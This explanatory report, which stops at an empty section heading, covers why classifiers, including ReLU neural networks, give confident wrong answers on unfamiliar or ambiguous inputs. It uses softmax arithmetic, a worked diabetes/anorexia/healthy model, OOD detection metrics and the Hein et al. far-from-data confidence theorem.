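# Why classifiers give confident wrong answers on unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs

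## What a classifier learns, and what it leaves undefined

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, reads an email and returns "spam" or "not spam"; other classifiers read photographs, scans or medical records. Most also return a number, such as 97%, which looks like the chance that the answer is right. Interpreting the number this way is often reasonable for inputs similar to the model's training data, but it can be badly wrong for two other kinds of input. An input may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of an airplane given to a model built to tell cats from dogs. Or it may resemble several classes at once, such as a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9. A model that must sort every patient record into diabetes, anorexia or healthy can encounter both problems. An input that someone deliberately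 chooses or alters to make a model err is called an adversarial example.

### Fitting a function to examples

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of inputs labelled with their correct classes. Training chooses a function, a rule that turns any input into an answer, from a large family of candidates that differ in their parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The training algorithm changes these numbers step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how much the function's answers disagree with the labels. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a survey of the field, states the goal as the lowest expected loss, which is the average over every possible pair of input and class, weighted by each pair's probability. Nobody knows those probabilities, so the algorithm minimises the average loss over the training set instead.

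That substitution assumes that the training examples and all later inputs are independent draws from the same probability distribution, the training distribution. New inputs may differ in their details, but they come in the same kinds and proportions as the old ones. An input that the training distribution never produces has zero weight in the average, so the function can return anything for it without changing the expected loss.

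A classifier returns an output for every input it can technically accept. The set of all such inputs, called the input domain, is far larger than any training set. If a medical record has 20 yes-or-no fields, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible records, since each field doubles the number. Ten thousand patients would cover only 0.95% of these, even if no two had the same record. Domingos points out in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* that with 100 such fields, a trillion examples cover about one part in 10¹⁸ of the domain. For the inputs without examples, no method does better than a coin flip unless it adds an assumption from outside the data, such as that similar inputs usually belong to the same class.

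But most of the million possible records will never match a real patient. Real examples cluster, an effect Domingos calls the "blessing of non-uniformity". Images of handwritten digits, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images, so even a simple method that copies the label of the most similar training examples classifies them quite well. The empty 99% is an unmodelled region, a part of the input domain with little or no training data, where the model's output is extrapolation. Its size is not an estimate of how often the model will err, because the extrapolation matters only when an actual input lands there. Such an input is usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD, meaning that the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. Inputs from a class that was absent in training also count as OOD.

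### Why a good test score does not cover the gaps

Before releasing a classifier, developers normally check it on a test set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training. This catches models that have only memorised their training examples. But the test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so it has the same gaps.

If one kind of record makes up one in a million draws from the training distribution, a test set of 10,000 records has about a 1% chance of containing even one. Two models that differ only on these records, with one right and the other wrong, would get identical scores about 99 times out of 100. If such records are never collected, the two scores are always identical.

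If a model with 98% test accuracy is used in a clinic where a tenth of the patients have a disease that is not among its classes, every answer about those patients will be wrong. Even if the model does as well as before on everyone else, its accuracy drops to about 88%, and nobody could have predicted the drop from the original test result. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Milder cases are common. The images change when a hospital buys a new camera, and influenza makes up more of the cases in winter. When doctors revise the definition of a disease, the same record may need a different label.

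### From raw scores to percentages

The percentage beside the answer comes from a short calculation at the end of the model. In a neural network, a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic, the last layer gives each class a raw score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With three classes and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the first class receives

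exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

where exp(z) is the constant 2.718… raised to the power z. The other two classes get the same treatment, with their own term on top. Softmax confidence is the largest of the three results.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and rabbit, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of cat is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

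| Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| −8, −9, −10 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Widening the gaps between the logits pushes the confidence towards 100%. Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the percentages unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Even if low values for every logit were a sign that the input fits none of the classes, the percentages would not show it.

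The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, sometimes does indicate that an input is unfamiliar. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared two images using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 photograph got a softmax confidence of 1.0, and a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes, got 0.99. The logarithm of the logits' summed exponentials, which depends on their overall level, separated the images much better, at 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second. This is one pair of images, picked as an illustration, but it shows that softmax can discard useful information in a real network.

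Because its outputs must sum to one, the classifier cannot answer "none of these." In an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), a cat-and-dog model given a picture of a cactus must still divide 100% between cat and dog. Given a picture of both animals, the same model may return 50% for each, although separate yes-or-no scores might have been 90% for cat and 90% for dog. A 50–50 output can therefore mean strong evidence for both classes or no evidence for either.

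The obvious repair is to add a class called "anything else", but it works only as well as developers can predict which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with a network for telling keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the training examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which have more in common with the known classes than with cups. Prediction is difficult in many settings (the paper mentions driving) because the surprises are different each time.

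### The chance of a class and the chance of an input

Softmax outputs are estimates of P(class given input): among all inputs exactly like this one, what share belongs to each class? That is a different quantity from P(input), which is how common such inputs are in the first place. The two are linked by a formula from elementary probability:

P(class given input) = P(class and input) / P(input)

Dividing by the number of patients who have a given record removes the record's frequency from the output. Suppose that among ten million patients, 1,000 have record A and 900 of those have a certain disease, while ten have record B and nine of those have the disease. The correct output is 90% in both cases, even though the first is based on a hundred times as many patients. For a record C that never appears, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The trained function still returns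 a number for C, and that number depends on the shape the function happened to take when the algorithm fitted it to other records.

This is why a sound classifier can confidently label an input that belongs to none of its classes. An airplane looks nothing like a cat or a dog, but Li and colleagues point out that it may share the features a model uses to separate the two, in which case the model will confidently label it as one of them. Choosing the best-fitting known label doesn't establish whether the input came from a different source. A second model could estimate P(input) directly, but Li and colleagues argue that this wouldn't establish it either, because the answer also depends on how probable the input is under the other source, and developers seldom know what that source will be.

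### Two kinds of uncertainty

A person who knows no Swahili might say 50–50 when asked whether a tossed coin shows heads or tails, and also when asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this pair of questions to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which a single percentage doesn't distinguish. More tosses won't make the next toss of a fair coin easier to predict, but a dictionary settles the meaning of the word.

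Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains however many examples of the same sort one collects, like uncertainty about the result of a coin toss. It is high for an ambiguous input, because the input's recorded features fit two or more classes and even a perfect model could not be sure which is right. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little relevant training data. More information can remove it, as a dictionary removes uncertainty about a word's meaning. Ideally, a model would report this kind of uncertainty in regions its training data doesn't cover.

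The border between data uncertainty and model uncertainty depends on what people choose to record. Two diseases may overlap on one measurement and separate cleanly once doctors add a second. Recording only the first measurement for more patients would never have separated them. However, the second measurement also enlarges the input domain, so the same number of patients covers less of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that model uncertainty tends to go up as data uncertainty comes down.

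The word "relevant" also matters in the definition of model uncertainty, because some data does nothing to reduce it. Textbooks often define model uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition is wrong as stated. In Young's construction, the input has only two possible values, 0 and 1. All the training examples have the value 0, and their labels are coin flips. A separate, hidden coin flip sets the label at 1 and has no effect on the labels at 0. A million more examples at 0 would not help predict the label at 1, but one labelled example at 1 would settle it. Similarly, a hospital that has only ever treated adults may learn little about children from another ten thousand adult records. Some researchers would drop the two-way split between kinds of uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and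 Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that it has become overloaded and confusing. The split is still good enough for distinguishing ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Checking confidence and acting on it

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. Calibration is a property of a batch of answers. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, though this doesn't help identify the wrong ones. A model that is well calibrated on familiar data may also not stay so when the data changes. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 experiment in which researchers corrupted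 test inputs at five levels of severity. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the corruption got worse, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty.

Abstention means declining to classify an input, usually so that a person can decide. A skin-image program might send a dermatologist every photograph it classifies with less than 90% confidence. This helps only if confidence is lower on the inputs the model gets wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe designs that abstain differently on ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, returning several classes when more than one fits and an empty list when none does.

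An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest one uses softmax confidence and treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. One of the two main measures of performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports an AUROC of 84% for softmax confidence, even on a dataset where many of the familiar images get low confidence. But ambiguous familiar inputs can make softmax confidence a much weaker detector. When Li and colleagues compared familiar photographs that each fitted several classes with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only around 60%.

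The other number, FPR95, is closer to what a user would notice. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, softmax confidence accepted 51% of unfamiliar images on average, against 33% for their score based on the level of the logits. Yet softmax confidence had an AUROC of 91% in those tests. A detector can have a high AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, and still accept half of the unfamiliar inputs at the threshold a clinic has chosen.

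## A model that sorts patients into diabetes, anorexia and healthy

In a workshop talk in March 2019, Nicolas Papernot, then a researcher at Google Brain, described a model that reads patients' records and predicts whether each patient has diabetes, has anorexia or is healthy. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (National Academies, 2019) summarises the talk in its chapter *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*. Papernot said that such a model works when new patients come from the same distribution as the training data, but that in the real world some patients are ambiguous, and the model gives them wrong or low-confidence answers. He said that much of the input domain is probably unmodelled, so some records would get "random output". He also said that an attacker can alter a legitimate-looking record so that the model misclassifies it.

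Papernot (2019) drew the example as a chart in the slides for an August talk, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, with age and weight as axes and regions for "Healthy", "Anorexia" and "Risk of diabetes". An older version, in the written report of a keynote with the same title (Papernot, 2018), describes a medical insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. A near-sighted patient belongs to none of these classes, but the model must still choose one.

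These are teaching examples, and Papernot reports no data, training run or test results for them. They illustrate how a model could fail, but we would need measurements to know how confident it would be when it does.

### A worked version with two fields

The following model is this report's own. Its round numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not medical estimates. It uses only age and weight, rescaled so that one unit is ten years or ten kilograms:

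a = (age − 40) / 10

w = (weight in kg − 70) / 10

The three classes are equally common. Each forms a round cloud on the chart, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and a standard deviation of one unit in every direction. The healthy cloud is centred at (0, 0), which represents a 40-year-old weighing 70 kg. The diabetes cloud is centred at (1.5, 2.5), a 55-year-old weighing 95 kg, and the anorexia cloud at (−2, −2.5), a 20-year-old weighing 45 kg.

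In a cloud of this shape, the density of patients at distance d from the centre is proportional to exp(−d²/2). The correct probability of a class is therefore its own exp(−d²/2) divided by the sum for all three classes. This is the softmax function with −d²/2 as the logit. For diabetes, multiplying out the squared distance gives

−d²/2 = −(a² + w²)/2 + 1.5a + 2.5w − 4.25

The term −(a² + w²)/2 is the same for every class. Since softmax depends only on the differences between logits, dropping that term changes none of the percentages. The remaining logits are:

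- healthy: 0
- diabetes: 1.5a + 2.5w − 4.25
- anorexia: −2a − 2.5w − 5.125

For patients who really come from the three clouds, these logits give exactly the right probabilities. The model classifies about 91.5% of such patients correctly, and no other classifier that uses only age and weight can beat it, because the clouds overlap. Here is what it returns for five patients:

| Patient | Logits (healthy, diabetes, anorexia) | Output |
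|---|---|---|
| Age 40, 70 kg | 0, −4.25, −5.125 | Healthy, 98% |
| Age 47.5, 82.5 kg | 0, 0, −9.75 | Healthy 50%, diabetes 50% |
| Age 40, 200 kg | 0, 28.25, −37.625 | Diabetes, all but 5 in 10 trillion |
| Healthy child, age 6, 20 kg | 0, −21.85, 14.175 | Anorexia, 99.9999% |
| Near-sighted, age 40, 70 kg | 0, −4.25, −5.125 | Healthy, 98% |

The 47.5-year-old's record lies exactly halfway between two centres, and the 50–50 output is correct. The near-sighted patient gets the same output as the first patient because the model has no field for eyesight. The two highest confidences in the table are for the 200 kg record and the child's record, which are least like any in the three clouds.

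### Why confidence rises far from the data

The 200 kg record fits diabetes very badly. It is 10.6 units from the centre of the diabetes cloud, and only about 4 in 10²⁵ diabetes patients would be that far out. But it fits healthy even worse, at 13 units from that centre, and softmax turns the difference between the two bad fits into near-certainty of diabetes. Every further 10 kg multiplies the odds of diabetes over healthy by about 12, so a 300 kg record would get an even higher confidence.

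The entry might be a typing error or a weight in pounds. 200 pounds is 91 kg, and the model gives a 40-year-old of that weight a 72% probability of diabetes. The mistake would then have replaced a moderately confident answer with one that looks certain.

The dropped term, −(a² + w²)/2, would have lowered all three logits for a record this far away. Without it, the score that Liu and colleagues built from the overall level of the logits would fail here. A higher score is supposed to mean a more familiar input, but the 200 kg record scores 28.25 and the typical healthy patient scores 0.02. With the term restored, the 200 kg record would score −56.25 and the ranking would be correct. Both sets of logits give identical percentages, so a training procedure that depends only on the percentages does not favor either set. The score may still work on a real network, but good percentages don't guarantee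 that it will.

The worked model gives the same answer to the same record every time, even in an unmodelled region, so it is misleading to call its output there "random". An attacker could look up the answer in advance. Papernot explains in the 2018 paper that high confidence suggests the training data allows no other label, but does not mean that the training data is relevant to the input. The worked model is simple, with straight lines between its classes, but the next section gives a proof that many neural networks also become more confident far from their data.

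### Adding a distance check

One possible safeguard is to reject any record that is too far from the nearest centre. For clouds of this shape, the share of a class whose squared distance from its centre exceeds c is exp(−c/2). A cut-off of c = 5.99 therefore keeps 95% of each class, and c = 9.21 keeps 99%.

The child's squared distance from the anorexia centre is 8.21. The 95% cut-off rejects the record, while the 99% cut-off accepts it and lets the model answer anorexia. Neither cut-off is mathematically wrong. About 1 in 60 real anorexia patients is at least as far from the centre as the child, so any cut-off that rejects the child also rejects some of them. In a clinic with 1,000 patients from the three classes, the stricter cut-off may send up to 50 to a doctor unnecessarily, compared with up to 10 for the looser one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the choice of threshold an inherent problem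 of methods like this.

The check can also be run separately for each class, with the model returning every class whose centre is close enough. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a design by Hechtlinger and colleagues that follows this idea, using a separate density model for each class. In the worked example it gives these lists:

| Patient | Squared distance to healthy, diabetes, anorexia | Classes kept at 95% | Classes kept at 99% |
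|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40, 70 kg (near-sighted or not) | 0, 8.5, 10.25 | Healthy | Healthy, diabetes |
| Age 47.5, 82.5 kg | 2.1, 2.1, 21.6 | Healthy, diabetes | Healthy, diabetes |
| Age 40, 200 kg | 169, 112.5, 244.25 | None | None |
| Child, age 6, 20 kg | 36.56, 80.26, 8.21 | None | Anorexia |

At 95%, the lists are a clear improvement on a single percentage. The ambiguous patient gets two classes, and the child and the 200 kg record get none. At 99%, the child gets the wrong diagnosis again, and even the most typical healthy patient has diabetes on their list. This happens because the cut-off has to extend to the middle of the healthy cloud to keep 99% of people with diabetes.

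No cut-off catches the near-sighted patient, whose distance from the healthy centre is zero.

### Reporting a false weight

Training adjusts a model's parameters using derivatives, which measure how quickly the error changes as each parameter changes. At the workshop, Papernot explained that an attacker can instead calculate how the error changes with the input and use that to find a damaging alteration. For the worked model, the attacker only needs to read the formula. Each kilogram adds 0.25 to the diabetes logit and each year of age adds 0.15, while the healthy logit stays at 0.

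A typical person with diabetes, aged 55 and weighing 95 kg, has a diabetes logit of 4.25, and the model returns diabetes with 98.6% confidence. Reporting 17 kg less lowers that logit to 0, so the model classifies the person as healthy if they report a weight just under 78 kg. Lying about age alone would be much harder, because the person would have to claim to be more than 28 years younger. They could also be classified as healthy by claiming to be just under 47.5 years old and to weigh just under 82.5 kg.

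At 78 kg the model's answer is close to 50–50, so a rule that sends answers below 90% confidence to a doctor would stop this particular lie. The patient could get past that rule by lying by another nine kilograms and reporting 69 kg. Papernot makes the same point in the 2018 paper: an attacker can probably adapt to the threshold, but doing so takes more effort.

The distance check doesn't detect either lie. The squared distance to the healthy centre is 2.9 at 78 kg and 2.3 at 69 kg, well inside both cut-offs. Many honest patients have records like these, so the attack doesn't need an unmodelled region. It works because healthy people and people with diabetes are close together on this chart and nobody has checked the weight.

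### Four causes of the wrong answers

The remaining errors have four different causes, and what fixes one may do nothing for another.

**Overlapping classes.** The 47.5-year-old's record is equally common among healthy people and people with diabetes. Data from more patients wouldn't change that, but another measurement could help, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. Suppose doctors also measure blood sugar, and the average readings of the two groups are three standard deviations apart. A reading typical of healthy people would lower this patient's probability of diabetes from 50% to about 1%, and one typical of people with diabetes would raise it to about 99%.

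Papernot (2018) suggests that the usual way of training neural networks is badly suited to patients like this one, because it treats every example as if it should get 100% confidence in its labelled class. Training does treat each label this way, but that doesn't necessarily make the model overconfident where classes overlap. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If many patients share this record and half have each of two labels, the average loss is 0.69 when the model gives each label 50%. If it gives 99% to healthy and 1% to the other label, the loss is 0.01 for half of them and 4.61 for the rest, or 2.31 on average, so training favours 50%. But if only one patient has the record, moving towards 100% on that patient's label always lowers the loss, so training no longer favours 50%. Real training sets are often closer to this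 second case, since few complex inputs occur twice.

For the child's record, by contrast, more data would help if it included children, who are missing from the current data. Imagine that healthy children made up 1% of the patients, with ages and weights centred on this record and the same one-unit spread, and that the three adult classes shared the rest equally. The correct answer would then change from anorexia at 99.9999% to healthy at 65%.

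A model can be confidently wrong because it has no class for a patient's condition. The insurer's model in the 2018 paper had a class for cancer, but the 2019 version doesn't. If a 60-year-old's weight has fallen to 50 kg because of cancer, the worked model assigns a 98% probability to healthy. The record is unusual for a healthy patient, since its squared distance from the healthy centre is 8, which is beyond the 95% cut-off but within the 99% cut-off. If developers added an equally common cancer class centred on records like this one, the model would assign a 98% probability to cancer instead. Adding a class is enough here because the recorded fields already separate these patients from the others.

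To identify the near-sighted patient, the model needs both a new class and an eyesight field. If near-sighted people were as common as the healthy class and had the same ages and weights, adding only the class would give this patient 49.5% healthy and 49.5% near-sighted, because the two classes would overlap. Adding only the eyesight field would leave the model with the same three answers. It is also debatable whether the original answer is wrong. Papernot counts any answer for a near-sighted patient as an error, but "low risk" of cancer and diabetes may well be true of someone who needs glasses, and so may "healthy", depending on what the people who labelled the data meant by it.

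A real network can lack a feature even when the input contains all the necessary information. Li and colleagues trained one on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance check on its internal features could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The check got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Photographs show plenty of differences between dogs and cats, but separating the three training classes didn't require them, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped heavily. The dogs are much like the near-sighted patient, because the check has no access to what sets them apart.

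These causes don't divide neatly into data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call evidence for several classes "conflict" and a lack of evidence for any class "ignorance", terms that fit the 47.5-year-old and the child well, respectively. The near-sighted patient's record shows neither, because it is in the middle of a well-populated class. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), which takes a statistical viewpoint, argues that the sources of uncertainty cannot always be divided into those two kinds. It covers omitted variables, such as eyesight here, and measurement error, which would include a mistyped weight.

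### Would a perfectly learned model make the same errors?

Papernot (2018) claims that a model will misclassify inputs such as the near-sighted patient's records "even if the model was perfectly learned", meaning that it recovered the underlying data distribution. The worked model tests this well because its formulas come directly from the three clouds and contain no training error. It still classifies the cancer patient as healthy. The claim is therefore right for inputs that belong to none of the classes, because every available answer is wrong.

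For the child and the 200 kg record, the claim depends on which distribution the model has learned. A perfect model of three groups of adults would classify the child as anorexic, but a perfect model of a population with 1% children would rate healthy as more likely. Now suppose one record in a million contains a random typing error, equally likely to produce any age up to 120 and any weight up to 300 kg. A record of age 40 and 200 kg would then be over 10¹⁷ times more likely to be an error than to come from one of the three clouds. A model of this wider distribution, with "typing error" among its answers, would classify the record as an error with near-certainty. A model makes these mistakes when it has perfectly learned a distribution that leaves out some of the records a clinic will receive.

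The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) formalizes a similar distinction for adversarial examples, which it defines as small changes to an input that turn a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one, although a human would still put the input in the same class. It defines a Bayes classifier as one that picks the more likely class for every input the data distribution can produce. A distribution "exhausts the domain" if every possible input either can come from it or is irrelevant, like an image of pure noise given to a model that separates pandas from wombats. If the classifier is a Bayes classifier and the distribution exhausts the domain, adversarial examples cannot exist, because every relevant input gets the correct answer.

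Even a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples when the data distribution doesn't cover every possible input. In one of the book's constructions, all the data lies on a short line segment, with one class on each half. The classifier's boundary crosses the segment at the right point but runs almost parallel to it. Every input on the segment gets the correct label, but a small step off the segment is enough to cross the boundary and change the label. The problem can't be detected from the data, because a boundary at right angles to the segment would also label every point correctly.

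This theorem limits Papernot's claim without refuting it. Perfect learning prevents errors on altered inputs if the distribution covers everything relevant. But the guarantee doesn't cover irrelevant inputs, and the book doesn't count a panda or wombat label on one as an adversarial example. Like the image of noise, a patient who fits none of the classes also falls outside the guarantee. The book's definition also excludes the false weight, because a doctor who saw only the altered record might be fooled too.

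Rejecting records because they are rare doesn't always help, even if a model has recovered the whole distribution and can calculate how rare each one is. The distance check already does something like this, and it doesn't always help, as its results for the near-sighted patient show. A further difficulty is that how dense the data is around an input depends on the units or coordinates in which people record it, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) found in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*.

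In the worked model, with weight in kilograms, the density is slightly higher at the child's record than at the record of a 40-year-old who weighs 120 kg, so a density check would rate the adult as more unusual. If the clinic records the logarithm of weight instead, the density at each record is multiplied by the weight in kilograms, and the adult's record becomes about five times as dense as the child's. The ranking reverses even though both scales carry the same information about the same patients. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak assumptions, some change of coordinates makes every input equally dense, so that density can't single any out. They conclude that a density check needs explicit assumptions about what counts as strange. In a clinic, those might come from people who know that a six-year-old shouldn't be compared with adults.

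Papernot said in the workshop's panel discussion that without some form of input validation, researchers will never produce a model that responds correctly to every possible input. A rule that accepts only adults between 30 and 180 kg would stop both the child and the 200 kg record before they reached the model, without relying on a confidence score or a choice between 95% and 99%. But it would also reject a real adult who weighs 200 kg, and it would accept the near-sighted patient, the cancer patient and the person who reports 69 kg.

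## Why neural networks can be most confident far from their data

The patient model was almost certain about the 200 kg record because its logits are straight-line functions of weight, so the gaps between them keep growing as weight increases. A neural network can bend its boundaries around the data, but in one of the most common designs, the logits still follow straight lines beyond the last bend, so the gaps between them can keep growing there too.

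### Fooling images

Researchers found that neural networks could be confident far from their data before they could explain why. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for meaningless images that accurate image classifiers would label with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which altered images at random, kept the highest-scoring one for each class, and repeated the process. They tested a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In fewer than 50 rounds, the algorithm produced images of static for each of the ten digits that the network identified as that digit with 99.99% confidence.

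A network trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When the program altered individual pixels, the median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. When it instead altered a formula that draws regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained a feature typical of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". To score highly, an image needs only the features that separate its class from the others.

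Nguyen and colleagues then put the fooling images in an extra class and retrained. After 15 repetitions, the digit network was no harder to fool. On ImageNet, a single repetition cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%, perhaps because the patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. Averaging three networks with different designs didn't prevent the problem. The search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

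One explanation is that a classifier can assign a class a much larger region of the input domain than its training examples occupy, so an image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling any of them. But researchers found such images by deliberately searching for them, so we can't tell from these results how often one would come up by accident.

### The theorem

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that high-confidence inputs to a family of ReLU networks can be found without a search. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When all the numbers in almost any input x are multiplied by a factor α, the softmax confidence in one of the classes tends to 100% as α grows.

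1. The network is linear on finitely many pieces of the input domain. Each hidden unit (a single max(0, z) inside the network) is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off, the network is only a chain of multiplications and additions, which collapses into one formula per class, fₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ. With N units there are at most 2ᴺ patterns. Each piece is also convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
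2. A ray from the origin eventually stays in one piece. Because the pieces are convex, the ray can't leave one and come back to it later. There are finitely many, so at some distance it enters a piece that it never leaves.
3. Inside that piece, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ). The second term is fixed, while the first grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax output for the class with the steepest logit is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes). As the gaps grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the output tends to 1.

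The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling, which includes many image classifiers. It requires that no two classes have the same slope v within a piece, and that inputs can grow without limit. "Almost any" input excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for steepest. The theorem doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high, which varies a great deal between networks.

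The proof holds for any weights the network ends up with. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) looks at training instead, and shows that the outputs of very wide ReLU networks trained in the standard way approach straight lines in every direction from the origin.

### A network with one input

Here is a made-up network with a single input x. All its training data lies between 0 and 4, with class A below 2 and class B above. It has two hidden units:

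h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 4)

The logit for A is always 6, and the logit for B is 3h₁ − 3.5h₂.

| x | Logit A | Logit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 6 | 0 | A, 99.75% |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | A, 95.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 50–50 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | B, 95.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | B, 99.75% |
| 16 | 6 | 6 | 50–50 |
| 40 | 6 | −6 | A, 99.9994% |
| 100 | 6 | −36 | A, all but 6 in 10¹⁹ |

Between 0 and 4 the network gives sensible answers. Beyond 4, the logit for B is 14 − 0.5x, so B's lead shrinks by half a point per unit and reaches zero at 16. After that, A leads by a growing margin. Confidence therefore falls until 16 and then rises, and far from the data the network predicts A even though the nearest training examples all belong to B.

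No training example activates h₂, so the training data doesn't affect its weight of −3.5. A weight of −2.5 would fit the data equally well, and the network would then label x = 100 as B with near-certainty.

For negative x, both units are off, so both logits are constant. Confidence in A stays at 99.75% however negative x becomes, instead of tending to 100%. This is the exception for classes with the same slope, but confidence is still very high. Hein and colleagues consider this exception hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless the output is constant. A similar flat side does sometimes appear in small networks. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks to predict x², using a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU. The outputs of 14 networks kept growing in both directions, but the output of the other levelled off on one side because all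 its units had switched off there.

A confident answer far from the training data can also be right. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on the function |x| around its corner continues it almost perfectly, because |x| is made of two straight lines. If every x above 2 belonged to class B, the network with the weight of −2.5 would be right at x = 100. But we can't tell from the data between 0 and 4 which of the two networks to trust.

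### Training on noise

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until a trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a digit network, 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. The resulting images are no longer valid, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. When the researchers forced the values back into that range, each network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

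Their remedy is to add noise images to the training and penalise high confidence on them. A stronger version first alters each noise image, within a fixed limit, to make the network as confident as possible, and then penalises high confidence on the altered image. The table gives average confidence for a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the lowest possible value is 10%.

| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
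|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The stronger version works very well on noise and fairly well on house numbers, and it does not reduce accuracy on familiar images. It makes no difference on photographs of other everyday things. The theorem still applies because the network is still piecewise linear. The median multiplier rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

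Developers can avoid the theorem's result only by changing the network's design. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) adds a "none of these" class whose logit depends on the squares of the network's last hidden values, so it eventually outgrows the other logits. In the one-input network, this logit could be 0.01(h₁² + h₂²) − 10. At x = 3 it is −9.9, too low to matter. At x = 40 it is 19, compared with 6 for A and −6 for B, so the new class gets a probability of over 99.999%.

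For negative x, however, both hidden values are zero, and the network still returns A with 99.75% confidence. Rashid and colleagues' general guarantee allows this because it rules out only confidence that tends all the way to 100%. They also prove a stronger result for ReLU networks, that the new class gets the highest probability far from the data, but this requires a condition that excludes flat regions like this one. Neither proof covers unfamiliar inputs closer to the data, where the method relies on having seen examples of unfamiliar images during training.

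### Comparing inputs with stored examples

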